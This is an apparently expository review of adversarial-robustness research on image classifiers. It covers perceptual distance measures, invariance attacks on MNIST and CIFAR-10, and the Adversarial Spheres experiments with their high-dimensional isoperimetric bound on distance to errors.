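A model can have such a large certified radius and still do well on the test set because of what Tramèr and colleagues call overly robust features. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so two different digits usually have at least one pixel that is black in one and white in the other, an L-infinity distance close to 1. Balls of radius 0.4 around them don't overlap, so a model can give each ball a single label without making a mistake on the data. But people can read a digit drawn in grey, so a change within the ball can alter which digit they see. Thresholding, which protects MNIST models against L-infinity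 noise, has the same flaw, since it erases a 4 drawn over a 1 in strokes just below the threshold.

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, repeated the comparison on the hand-altered digits and then tried to train models against both kinds of attack.

| MNIST model | Unaltered digits | PGD, L-infinity 0.3 | Invariance attacks |
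|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial training | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Both kinds of example together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both together gave a compromise between the two. Ten volunteers had to label 500 of the training images by hand, because the algorithm that made the images often gave them the wrong label. When the researchers retrained the ordinary model on the algorithm's labels instead, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%. The two attack columns are based on only 100 test images each, so only the large gaps are meaningful.

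### Label changes in photographs

Researchers usually assume that the 8/255 budget used for CIFAR-10, which is far smaller than MNIST's 0.3, is too small to alter a label. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked that assumption in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best model failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled all the attacked versions. An image counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence.

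By that rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack produced a clear picture of something else, and most participants made the same mistake as the model. The others showed no recognisable object. Assuming people would label all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be about 90%, close to the ceiling the team's scaling law predicted for models. Leaving out the invalid images raised the model's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

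Three raters from the research team are too few to determine the exact share, and some images were hard to read even before the attack. But AutoAttack searched for images that fool the model rather than people, so the ball may contain more label changes than this study found.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) likewise reports that successful attacks at 8/255 "not infrequently" changed what people saw, but it gives no count. A perturbation can be easy to notice without stopping someone from recognising the object. People readily spotted perturbations of 8/255 in the human trials in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025).

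At 16/255 the conflict affects training. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) shows a CIFAR-10 frog that an attack has made look partly like a deer. In adversarial training, the model is still trained to answer "frog" for such an image. Raising the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered a PGD-trained model's clean accuracy from 81.1% to 64.9%. But other changes of up to 16/255 leave the frog looking like a frog, and a defender would like the model to resist those.

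Addepalli and colleagues therefore treat the two cases differently, in alternate training steps. In one step, the attack must keep its LPIPS distance small, which makes it likely to preserve the label, and the model is trained to keep its prediction unchanged. In the next, the attack is unrestricted within the ball, and the model's prediction may move part of the way towards its prediction on an even stronger attack. The method improved robustness at both budgets. But it uses the network's own predictions in place of human judgement, and LPIPS separated the two kinds of change only when computed with an adversarially trained network.

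### Is a perfect distance as hard as the task?

Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody should expect to find a perfect distance before solving classification itself. They call a distance *d* aligned with the true label if every input with the same label as *x* is closer to *x* than any input with a different label:

$$c(x_1) = c(x),\;\; c(x_2) \ne c(x) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; d(x, x_1) < d(x, x_2)$$

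Suppose a distance always put an input closer to examples of its own class than to examples of any other class. One labelled example of each class would then be enough to classify any new input correctly, by giving it the label of the nearest example. Ten labelled pictures would give a perfect CIFAR-10 classifier, so finding such a distance must be at least as hard as building that classifier.

Conversely, a perfect classifier can be used to define an aligned distance. The distance is 0 between an input and itself, 1 between two different inputs with the same label, and 2 between inputs with different labels. This obeys all the rules of a distance, but it's useless to a defender, who would already have the perfect classifier.

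The reasoning is sound, but the definition requires more than a defender needs. Under it, a photograph of a cat must be closer to a cartoon cat than to any photograph of a dog. A defender might only want a radius within which the label never changes, and a tiny radius that contains almost nothing would meet that requirement. The difficulty returns if the radius must also include every harmless change, because checking which example's ball contains a new input would again classify it perfectly. The argument does not rule out a distance with a radius that includes some harmless changes, such as faint noise and small rotations, and no harmful ones.

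No distance that varies smoothly with the pixels can meet the definition. If a 3 can turn gradually into an 8, there are two nearly identical images on either side of the border. A smooth distance between them is close to zero, but an aligned distance would have to place every other 3 even closer to the 3 in that pair. Tuning an L*p* norm or LPIPS therefore can't make it aligned. The argument also assumes that every input has one true label, but people couldn't agree on 18 of the 100 digits in the L0 study.

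A defender needs a distance that stays accurate under attack, and finding one is as hard as robust classification. Networks now classify ordinary photographs very well and yield useful distances, including LPIPS, but attackers can fool those distances too.

### Scoring the direction of a change

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, give up the idea of a single distance for all inputs. Their score, called projected displacement (PD), depends on the image and on the direction of the change as well as its size. In the ideal version, a direction *u* is unsafe for an image *x* if moving far enough along it alters the true label, and *g*(*x*, *u*) is how far one can go before that happens. The score of a change δ is

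$$d_{PD}(x,\delta) = \max_{u\ \text{unsafe}} \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u\rangle,\, 0)}{g(x,u)}$$

where ⟨δ, *u*⟩ is the distance that δ travels along *u*. A score of 1 means that the change has gone as far in some unsafe direction as the label allows. Any change that alters the label scores at least 1, so the perfect classifier is fully robust to changes that score less, which no L*p* ball of useful size can promise.

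Nobody knows the true borders between classes, so the working version estimates them from training images. For each other class, it picks 50 representative images and treats the straight line from *x* to each of them as an unsafe direction, which makes 49,950 directions per image on ImageNet. It assumes the label changes halfway along each line.

Take a two-pixel image at (0, 0) whose only representative from another class lies at (4, 0), ignoring the limits on brightness. The assumed border is 2 away. A change of (3, 0) scores 1.5 and is not allowed. Changes of (−3, 0) and (0, 3) have the same L2 length but score 0. A change of (1, 5) is longer than all three and scores 0.5.

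Muthukumar and colleagues tested whether distances could separate harmless from harmful changes to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The changes they regarded as harmless were 150 corruptions (30 types, such as blur, fog and compression, at five strengths). For harmful changes, they used the full difference between two photographs from different classes. Many of the corruptions were as large as the harmful changes in L-infinity, so no L-infinity limit could separate the two groups. PD mostly separated them, about as well as DreamSim, a neural-network distance tuned on human judgements of similarity. The harmful changes made this a fairly easy test, since replacing one photograph with another is much cruder than turning a frog into a deer within 16/255.

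They also retested six robust ImageNet models with an attacker who had to satisfy both an L-infinity limit and a PD limit.

| Model | Accuracy, L-infinity 16/255 | Accuracy, with the PD limit added |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 25% | 32% |
| Swin-B | 12% | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 10% | 19% |
| ConvNeXt-B-ConvStem | 9% | 19% |
| ViT-S-ConvStem | 5% | 13% |
| XCiT-L12 | 4% | 17% |

XCiT-L12 rose from last place to fifth and came within two points of the models just above it. The other five kept their order, apart from a tie. Any extra limit weakens the attacker, so the rise in every score is not evidence for PD. The researchers ran AutoAttack under the L-infinity limit alone and then projected the results onto the PD limit. An attack that searched within both limits from the start might succeed more often and might change the ranking.

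Two refinements changed each model's accuracy by at most one point. One counts only the part of the image that shows the object, and the other weights each unsafe direction by how closely the two classes are related.

### What the direction score assumes

The method assumes that 50 images can represent a class and that the border lies halfway between the original image and each of them. Muthukumar and colleagues describe both assumptions as heuristics. A change that alters the true label can get a low score if no representative image differs from the original in that direction. The method also needs the original's true label to decide which classes count as "other", so a deployed system can't apply it to an unlabelled upload.

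Changes that destroy a picture without making it resemble another class can also be scored as harmless. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 has an L2 length of about 116 on an ImageNet photograph, but it moves the image only about 0.3 along any particular direction. The noise therefore gets a low score even where it hides small details. The researchers consider this tolerance of noise an advantage, which is true as long as people can still recognise the object.

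The set of changes below a given PD score is also convex, meaning that if it contains two changes, it contains every blend of them. Convexity lets an attack project onto the set efficiently, as it can with a norm ball, but harmless changes don't form a convex set. In the striped image, for example, the one-pixel slide is harmless, but an equal blend of the original and the shifted image is a uniform grey. Any PD limit or L*p* ball that allows the slide must therefore allow the grey image too.

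## What did the Adversarial Spheres experiments find?

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied an artificial task in which a simple formula gives the true label. Experiments on photographs depend on someone's judgement of the true label, because nobody has a formula that separates cats from dogs. Gilmer and Goodfellow, two of the seven authors, also wrote the critique of norm-ball research that appeared later in 2018. The team presented the work at a workshop that year and retitled the final version *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*.

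### Telling two spheres apart

The classifier has to tell which of two hollow spheres a point lies on. Both are centered at the origin, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. Each input is equally likely to come from either sphere, and its direction from the origin is random. Most of the experiments used 500 dimensions. To draw an input, the researchers took 500 random numbers from a normal distribution and rescaled the resulting vector to length 1 or 1.3.

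A few lines of code solve the task perfectly by checking whether the input's length exceeds 1.15. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, point out that this classifier stays correct under every change to the input of up to 0.15. No classifier can guarantee more, because the spheres are 0.3 apart.

The researchers could generate unlimited data, knew the true label of every point, and could make the task harder by adding dimensions. They chose the radius of 1.3 somewhat arbitrarily and did not study other gaps between the spheres in detail.

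Adversarial Spheres set out to test then-current explanations for adversarial examples. One was that neural networks behave too much like straight-line functions, so tiny changes to many inputs add up. Another was that weight matrices magnify small changes as they pass through the network.

Adversarial Spheres mainly aimed to test the explanation that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. Natural images fill only a thin sliver of pixel space, and a network is never trained on anything outside it, so its answers there could be arbitrary. Several defences of the period relied on this idea, including Defense-GAN and PixelDefend, which use generative models to move an input back towards natural images. The idea is hard to check on natural images because nobody knows their manifold exactly. In the spheres task, the manifold is known to be the two spheres, so an attacker can search for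 errors without leaving them.

### An attack that stays on the sphere

Gilmer and colleagues changed the projection in PGD. The attack starts at a random point on one of the spheres and takes small steps that raise the loss, as in standard PGD. After each step, it rescales the point to its original length, which puts it back on its sphere.

In two dimensions, a step might take the point (1, 0) to (1, 0.1), which is 1.005 from the origin. Dividing both coordinates by 1.005 puts the point back on the inner sphere, at (0.995, 0.0995).

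This attack needs no ε, because the rescaling preserves the true label however far the point moves. Every error is also a point that could have been drawn from the data distribution, as likely as any other point on its sphere.

The researchers ran the PGD attack until the first error to estimate the distance to the nearest error, and until the loss stopped rising to find a worst-case error. PGD may miss the nearest error, so the measured distances can be too large but not too small.

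### A network with no visible errors

The first model was a ReLU network, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. It had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and trained on 50 million distinct points. It then classified 20 million new points without a mistake, which puts its error rate below about one in 7 million with 95% confidence, though not necessarily at zero.

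The attack nevertheless found errors on the sphere, and they were close to typical points:

| Distance in 500 dimensions | Length |
|---|---|
| Random point to the nearest error found on its sphere, on average | 0.18 |
| Gap between the two spheres | 0.30 |
| Closest pair among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere | 1.25 |
| Typical pair of random points on the inner sphere | 1.41 |

The last two rows show how sparsely training points cover a high-dimensional sphere. Even with 50 million training points, a new point on the inner sphere is usually more than 1.2 away from the nearest one in its own class. An error 0.18 away is therefore far closer than any training point.

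Errors also existed off the spheres, on average about half as far away as those on the spheres. So the off-manifold explanation was partly right, since leaving the manifold makes errors easier to reach. But an attacker doesn't have to leave it, which is a problem for any defence that returns inputs to the manifold. *Fortified Networks* (2018), which adds such a correction to a network's hidden layers, acknowledges that a version trained only to reconstruct normal data could not stop every adversarial example.

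Plots of the decision boundary show why random testing missed the problem. The boundary was close to the ideal circle of radius 1.15 in a flat slice along two random directions. But in a slice along two directions chosen by the attack, the network misclassified the entire circle where the slice meets the outer sphere. Random points almost never lie near such a slice.

The results depended heavily on the number of dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues found no errors when the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions. A gradient attack can miss errors, so this doesn't prove there were none.

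Part of the ReLU network's weakness might come from batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using statistics from each batch of training data. The ReLU network used it in both hidden layers. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that it lowered one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under an L-infinity attack from 52.9% to 35.7%, while slightly raising its clean accuracy. On the spheres task, they found that it made training more sensitive to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. That finding doesn't show how much of the ReLU network's weakness in 500 dimensions came from batch normalisation.

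### A network simple enough to solve by hand

Locating a ReLU network's errors from its weights is hard, so Gilmer and colleagues built a network whose errors they could calculate. It has one hidden layer, and each hidden unit squares the value it receives. The network adds up the squares, multiplies the total by one constant and adds another.

Some matrix algebra reduces the whole network to one short expression. If *z* is the input after a rotation, the network draws its boundary where

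$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$$

and answers "inner" when the sum is below 1. The rotation makes no difference to the task, because a sphere looks the same from every direction. The boundary is an ellipsoid, a sphere stretched or squeezed along its axes, and each coefficient α<sub>i</sub> sets the length of one axis. With every α<sub>i</sub> equal to 0.756, it is the ideal sphere of radius 1.15.

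The network is perfect only if every coefficient lies between 1/1.69 (about 0.592) and 1:

- On the inner sphere, the squares *z*<sub>i</sub>² add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the coefficients. If any coefficient is above 1, an attacker can put the whole length of the point along that axis. The sum then exceeds 1, and the network answers "outer".
- On the outer sphere, the squares add up to 1.3², or 1.69. If any coefficient is below 1/1.69, a point lying along that axis has a sum below 1, and the network answers "inner".

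With 1,000 hidden units and enough data, the network learned a perfect boundary in 500 dimensions. With a fixed training set of a million points, it did not, although its error rate was far too low for any practical test set to detect. The paper's text reports that 325 of this model's 500 coefficients were outside the allowed range and estimates the error rate at about 10⁻²⁰, while a figure caption gives 394 wrong coefficients and an error rate of about 10⁻¹¹. The two sets of figures may describe different training runs, but in both, well over half of the coefficients were wrong.

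### Why wrong coefficients cancel out

A random point in 500 dimensions spreads its length almost evenly over all the axes, so each *z*<sub>i</sub>² is about 1/500 on the inner sphere, and the sum is close to the average of the coefficients. The network classifies typical points correctly as long as that average is between 0.592 and 1, so coefficients that are too high can offset ones that are too low.

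Suppose 250 of the coefficients are 1.2 and the other 250 are 0.4. All of them are outside the allowed range, but their average is 0.8, so a typical inner point gives a sum of about 0.8 and a typical outer point gives about 1.35. The network labels both correctly.

An attacker only has to shift some of the point's length towards the axes with the high coefficients. If a share *s* of the squared length lies along those axes, the sum on the inner sphere is 0.4 + 0.8*s*, which exceeds 1 when *s* exceeds 0.75. A typical point starts at *s* = 0.5. Moving it along the sphere to *s* = 0.75 rotates it by 15 degrees, a distance of only 0.26.

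To estimate how often random points end up in such places, Gilmer and colleagues wrote each point as a list of bell-curve numbers *u*<sub>i</sub> divided by the list's length. A point on the inner sphere is then an error when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} (\alpha_i - 1)\, u_i^2 > 0$$

This is a sum of many independent random terms, so by the central limit theorem it roughly follows a bell curve. Each *u*<sub>i</sub>² has mean 1 and variance 2, which gives the sum's mean and standard deviation:

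$$\mu = \sum_i (\alpha_i - 1), \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{2\sum_i (\alpha_i - 1)^2}$$

The error rate is the probability that a value drawn from a bell curve with this mean and spread exceeds zero. For the network with coefficients of 1.2 and 0.4, μ is −100 and σ is about 14.1, so an error requires a value more than about seven standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻¹³.

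Estimates this small are rough because the central limit theorem is least accurate far from the mean. An exact calculation for the same network gives about 10⁻¹⁷, tens of thousands of times lower. The published rates of 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻²⁰ come from the same approximation, so they are better evidence that errors are extremely rare than of the exact error rate.

A network can ignore many directions completely and still make very few errors. Each hidden unit can supply at most one non-zero coefficient, so a network with 1,000 units trained on spheres in 2,000 dimensions must leave at least 1,000 coefficients at zero. Those coefficients are below the 0.592 needed to avoid errors on the outer sphere, so the network must misclassify some points there. After training, its estimated error rates were still only 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one. Very low test error therefore needed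 a much smaller network than zero error did. The classifier that Jacobsen and colleagues built to ignore ten coordinates of the same spheres relies on the same effect.

This cancellation may also explain why low dimensions were safe. In two dimensions, about one random point in five has more than 90% of its squared length along the first axis, so a wrong coefficient soon produces a visible mistake that training can correct. In 500 dimensions, fewer than one random point in 10²⁰⁰ does.

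### Errors that training creates

To test whether the wrong coefficients were left over from a poor starting point, Gilmer and colleagues started a quadratic network with every coefficient inside the allowed range, so that it made no errors anywhere, and then trained it in the usual way. Training pushed coefficients out of the range, the average loss and the worst-case loss diverged, and the network began to make errors.

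Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training points, which are nearly all typical. The loss on typical points depends mostly on the average of the coefficients, so small random variations in the training sample can push an individual coefficient out of range with almost no effect on the loss. Training doesn't correct the coefficient because the points that would reveal the error never appear in the sample.

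This is direct evidence that a model can have errors near typical points for reasons other than a lack of capacity or a failure to find a good solution. But the evidence comes from an unusually simple network, and the researchers thought the spheres were unlikely to capture all the complexity of natural images. The paper's theorem, which relates the distance to errors to the error rate alone, holds for any model on the spheres.

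### Later classifiers that solve the task robustly

Some later descriptions overstate the result. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues write that adversarial examples exist on the spheres "even for an optimal classifier". But the classifier that puts its boundary at length 1.15 has no adversarial examples within 0.15 of any input, and the perfect quadratic network makes no errors anywhere on the spheres. The difficulty is getting ordinary training to find such a classifier.

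Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) proved in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* that another procedure does nearly as well with a modest amount of data. It relies on distances between random points being predictable in high dimensions. Two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and one on each about 1.64. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point therefore fails on the outer sphere, where that training point is usually an inner one.

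Garg and colleagues instead link every pair of points closer than about 1.49. This links nearly all the inner points to one another and leaves the outer points with no links. They then compute features from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the links. A new point's features depend only on whether it joins the linked group, and a change of up to 0.0375 doesn't alter that, except for a share of points that shrinks exponentially with the dimension. This guaranteed radius is a quarter of the best possible. The result is a proof about spheres, not about a trained network, and it relies on a regularity in the distances that photographs don't have.

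Głuch and Urbanke start from any accurate classifier and repair it by dividing space into small random cells and giving each cell the label that the original classifier most often assigns to data inside it. Most points lie well inside their cells, so a small change doesn't alter their label. But on the spheres, the size of the change that the proof covers shrinks in proportion to 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions. Głuch and Urbanke also note that their guarantee may be unsatisfactory when the original classifier's error rate is extremely low, as it was for Gilmer and colleagues' networks.

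Changing a single setting fixed a related failure. In 2019, Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network on two spheres, then moved each training point straight in or out onto the other sphere. The network classified ordinary test points correctly but misclassified every moved point. This was an invariance attack because each moved point's true class changed while the network's prediction stayed the same.

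Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, traced the failure to networks relying on a point's direction more than its length. If a ReLU network has no bias terms (constants added inside the network), multiplying its input by 1.11 multiplies its output by 1.11, so the sign of the output, which decides the label, can't change. A bias in the output layer lets the point's length affect the label.

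Bachmann and colleagues experimented with 100-dimensional spheres with radii of 1 and 1.11. For infinitely wide networks, they proved that accuracy on the moved points jumps between fixed values as the bias or the amount of data grows. With equal classes, those values are 0%, 50% and 100%. A network with layers 1,000 units wide behaved the same way, and a large enough bias removed the failure completely. But they tested only one moved copy of each training point and didn't search the spheres for nearby errors like those Gilmer and colleagues had found.

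Chetan and Kwatra (2022), in *Distance Learner*, trained a network to predict a point's distance from each sphere instead of its class, then assigned the point to the closer sphere. They made training points by moving existing points a known distance off the surface. They used the original radii, but their spheres had only 50 dimensions and lay in a 500-dimensional space, because estimates put the intrinsic dimension of popular image datasets below 50.

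An ordinary classifier again made no mistakes on random test points but failed under PGD. This is consistent with finding no errors on spheres below 100 dimensions, because Chetan and Kwatra's attacker could move points off the spheres in hundreds of directions in which the data don't vary. The distance-predicting network was much more robust than the ordinary one and about as robust as adversarially trained networks.

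The researchers tested the method only on synthetic data. To measure how far a training point has moved from the surface, the method needs the surface's local shape, which it estimates from neighbouring points. This worked on the spheres. On a second dataset of two interleaved spirals, the estimate was too poor for the robustness test, so the researchers had to supply the exact shape from a formula. No such formula is known for photographs.

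## Why does a tiny error rate put an error near almost every point?

The networks trained on the two spheres made almost no errors, yet an attacker who started from a random point usually found an error a short distance away. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), the final version of *Adversarial Spheres*, proves a theorem that explains much of this. The theorem uses only the size of the region where a model errs and the shape of a high-dimensional sphere, and no facts about neural networks.

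Let *E* be the set of points on the inner sphere that a model misclassifies. The error rate μ(*E*) is the share of the sphere that *E* covers, and *d*(*E*) is the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest point of *E*. For small error rates, Theorem 5.1 amounts to

$$d(E) \;\lesssim\; \frac{z}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad z = \Phi^{-1}(1-\mu(E))$$

where *n* is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative probability. In other words, a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds *z* with probability μ(*E*). For an error rate of 1%, *z* is 2.33.

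### Random points lie close to every equator

Any line through the centre of the sphere can serve as an axis, with a pole at each end. A point's height is its coordinate along that axis, which runs from −1 at one pole to 1 at the other and is 0 at the equator.

Random points on an ordinary globe are spread evenly over all heights. On a unit sphere in *n* dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/*n*. A point's height is one of these coordinates, so it is typically about 1/√*n*, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions.

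The full formula makes the frequency of points at height *h* proportional to

$$(1-h^2)^{(n-3)/2}$$

When *n* = 3, the exponent is zero, so every height is equally common. When *n* = 500, the exponent is 248.5, so points at height 0.1 are 8% as common as points on the equator, and points at height 0.3 are less than a ten-billionth as common.

As *n* grows, this formula approaches a bell curve with variance 1/*n*. Klartag (2025), in *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets*, shows that the error in the approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, and credits the observation to Émile Borel's 1914 book on the theory of gases. The poles were chosen arbitrarily, so most points lie close to any given equator.

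### How far away is a cap?

A spherical cap is the part of the sphere above some height, like the region around a globe's North Pole. Suppose a model's errors fill a cap that covers 1% of a sphere of radius 1. On a globe, that cap starts at height 0.98, close to the pole. In 500 dimensions, it starts 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 2.33/√500 = 0.104, which is a latitude of only 6 degrees.

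A random point at height *h* reaches the cap by moving straight towards the pole. This close to the equator, the surface is almost parallel to the line between the poles, so the distance is about 0.104 − *h*. Heights average to zero, so the average distance is about 0.104, or *z*/√*n*.

The estimate *z*/√*n* counts points already inside the cap as having negative distances, when their distance is zero. Correcting this raises the average by only 0.0002 at a 1% error rate, but the difference matters when errors are common. Gilmer and colleagues stated their theorem for error rates up to 50%. At 50%, the cap is a half-sphere and *z*/√*n* is zero, but the true average distance to it in 500 dimensions is about 0.018.

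The proof sketch in the paper's appendix has two mistakes. It computes *z* from μ(*E*) instead of 1 − μ(*E*), which makes *z* negative, and it multiplies the distance by √2 without a reason. The formula in the main text has neither mistake. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) derives the same formula for the cap of a solid ball, whose volume in high dimensions is mostly near its surface.

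It is also possible to check the result without the bell curve. According to a bound in *Metric Entropy and Concentration of Measure in Classical Spaces*, a cap that starts *t* radians above the equator covers at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-nt^2/2}$$

of the sphere, for every *n* above 2. In 500 dimensions, a cap that covers 1% must therefore start within 0.125 of the equator. The bell curve gives the more accurate figure of 0.104.

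### Why no other shape keeps errors farther away

A model's errors need not form a cap, but the isoperimetric inequality shows that any other error set of the same size is, on average, at least as close to a random point as a cap would be.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) recounts the classical form of the isoperimetric inequality, which is that a sphere has the smallest surface of all closed shapes with a given volume. On the surface of a sphere, the cap is the region with the smallest border for its size. A region expands across its border, so a region with a small border grows slowly. An expanded cap is still a cap, so it remains the slowest-growing shape at every stage.

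Let *E*<sub>ε</sub> be the ε-expansion of *E*, the set of all points within ε of an error. For every ε, *E*<sub>ε</sub> covers at least as much of the sphere as the ε-expansion of a cap of the same size. The average distance adds up, over all values of ε, the share of points that are still farther than ε from an error:

$$d(E) = \int_0^\infty \big(1 - \mu(E_\varepsilon)\big)\, d\varepsilon$$

A cap leaves the largest share uncovered at every ε, so it gives the largest average. Here are three arrangements of a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions:

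| Where the errors are | Average distance from a random point |
|---|---|
| One cap | 0.104 |
| Two caps at opposite poles, 0.5% each | 0.080 |
| A thin band around an equator | 0.035 |

The two caps each start slightly higher than the single cap, but a random point can head for the nearer one.

An expanding cap also shows how low and high dimensions differ. Both columns below start with a cap that covers 1% of the sphere.

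| Distance | Share of points within that distance, 3 dimensions | Share of points within that distance, 500 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.6% | 11% |
| 0.10 | 2.2% | 46% |
| 0.15 | 3.0% | 85% |
| 0.20 | 4.0% | 98% |

In 500 dimensions, then, any model that errs on 1% of the sphere has an error within 0.20 of at least 98% of points.

### The bound in numbers

The table lists the greatest possible average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error, in units of the sphere's radius. The two larger dimensions match the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image and an ImageNet image, but the distances apply to spheres, not to real images.

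| Error rate | *n* = 500 | *n* = 3,072 | *n* = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.057 | 0.023 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.104 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| 0.1% | 0.138 | 0.056 | 0.008 |
| 1 in a million | 0.213 | 0.086 | 0.012 |

The distance to the nearest error grows slowly as the error rate falls. In 500 dimensions, a model has to cut its error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000 to double that distance from 0.104 to 0.208.

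The error rate a model can have falls sharply as the number of dimensions, *n*, grows. To keep the nearest error an average of 0.1 away, a model can make one mistake in about 80 points when *n* = 500, but only one in about 67 million when *n* = 3,072.

An attacker has to choose the right direction to benefit from these short distances. A step of 0.104 straight towards the pole takes a typical point to the 1% cap. A step of the same length in a random direction usually changes the point's height by only about 0.005, because a random direction is almost at right angles to the line between the poles. Random noise would have to be about 22 times as long to regularly change the height as much as the direct step does, which is why a model can tolerate a lot of noise and still be easy to attack.

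*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* calls a related effect "a blessing of high dimensions". It describes a setting in which resisting every perturbation in a ball lowers accuracy. If the model only has to resist all but a fixed small share of them, the loss of accuracy shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows.

### Sixty networks compared with the bound

The theorem limits how far away errors can be, but a real network's errors could be much closer than that limit. Gilmer and colleagues tested this in 500 dimensions with three designs: the two-layer ReLU network, the quadratic network, and a larger ReLU network with eight layers of 2,000 units and 29 million parameters. They trained each design with five amounts of data (1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 100,000 and unlimited points), and repeated each combination four times from different random starting weights, for a total of 60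 networks.

They measured each network several times during training. They estimated the error rate from a million random points, and the average distance to an error by running the attack that stays on the sphere from 100 random points. They also checked the formula *z*/√*n* by measuring the distances from a million random points to actual caps.

Whenever Gilmer and colleagues could measure it, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the maximum possible for that error rate. The networks' errors were therefore about as far from typical points as if they had formed a single cap, although the networks weren't trained to achieve this. The researchers were surprised that the eight-layer network followed the same curve as the much simpler quadratic one, and took this as evidence that the two networks' decision boundaries had similar geometry.

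Some networks appeared slightly better than the bound, which is impossible. This is partly because the attack can miss the nearest error and so overstate the distance to it. The same flaw may make the other networks look closer to the bound than they are.

The comparison also leaves out the most accurate networks, because a million test points can't measure an error rate far below one in a million. Two examples suggest that such networks can have average distances well below the bound. The ReLU network with no observed errors had an average distance to the nearest error of 0.18, while a cap small enough to fit its test results on the inner sphere would be at least 0.22 away. The hypothetical quadratic network with coefficients of 1.2 and 0.4 has errors about 0.26 from a typical point, compared with about 0.38 for a cap with the same error rate.

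### What follows on the spheres

Gilmer and colleagues concluded that, on this dataset, the only way to make a model significantly more robust is to reduce its error rate. A network already at the bound can increase its average distance to the nearest error only by making fewer errors. In 500 dimensions, no defence that leaves 1% of the inner sphere misclassified can raise that distance above 0.104. A network that falls short of the bound could still gain some distance by gathering its scattered errors into one place.

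A lower error rate raises the upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, but it doesn't guarantee that errors will be farther away, as the networks with tiny error rates show.

The theorem applies to each sphere separately. A model with an overall error rate of 1% might make all its mistakes on the inner sphere, where its error rate would be 2%. Every point on the outer sphere would then be at least 0.3 from the nearest error.

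Gilmer and colleagues also concluded that adversarial errors are not a special kind of error. The isoperimetric argument applies to the points that a model classifies correctly too, because they form a set that expands quickly. In 500 dimensions with a 1% error rate, the average misclassified point is at most about 0.015 from a correctly classified one. So an ordinary mistake found by random testing is very close to a correctly classified point, much like a mistake found by an attacker.

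They inferred that there was "no hope" of finding a feature that shows an adversarial example was tampered with. This holds for attacks that stay on the sphere, where random sampling could have produced every error. An attack that leaves the sphere can be detected on this dataset, because the altered point no longer has length 1 or 1.3.

These two conclusions may not carry over to photographs. The derivation relies on the sphere being the same in every direction, but Gilmer and colleagues found that handwritten digits vary far more in some directions than in others, so errors could be farther away.

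### Does the theorem apply to a perfect classifier?

The theorem covers accuracies from 50% up to, but not including, 100%, where there are no errors for a point to be near. As the error rate falls towards zero, *z* grows without limit and the bound no longer rules anything out.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore misread the theorem when they claim that even an optimal classifier is vulnerable on the spheres. The claim also conflicts with a later passage in their paper, where they note that the error-region definition behind Theorem 5.1 makes sense only for classifiers that are not ideal.

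Gilmer and colleagues had tried to prevent the confusion by contrasting their work with an impossibility theorem that does cover perfect classifiers, and by explaining that they did not aim to present a dataset that is hard to solve. Głuch and Urbanke applied the cap argument only to classifiers with at least a given error rate, and treated the perfect classifier, with its boundary at 1.15, separately.

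Perfect accuracy does not guarantee robustness either. If every coefficient of the quadratic network were 0.99, the network would classify both spheres perfectly, but its boundary would lie only 0.005 outside the inner sphere, so a tiny outward push would change its classification of any inner point. Theorem 5.1 concerns only errors on the spheres. Neither this network nor the classifier with its boundary at 1.15 makes any, so the theorem doesn't distinguish them.

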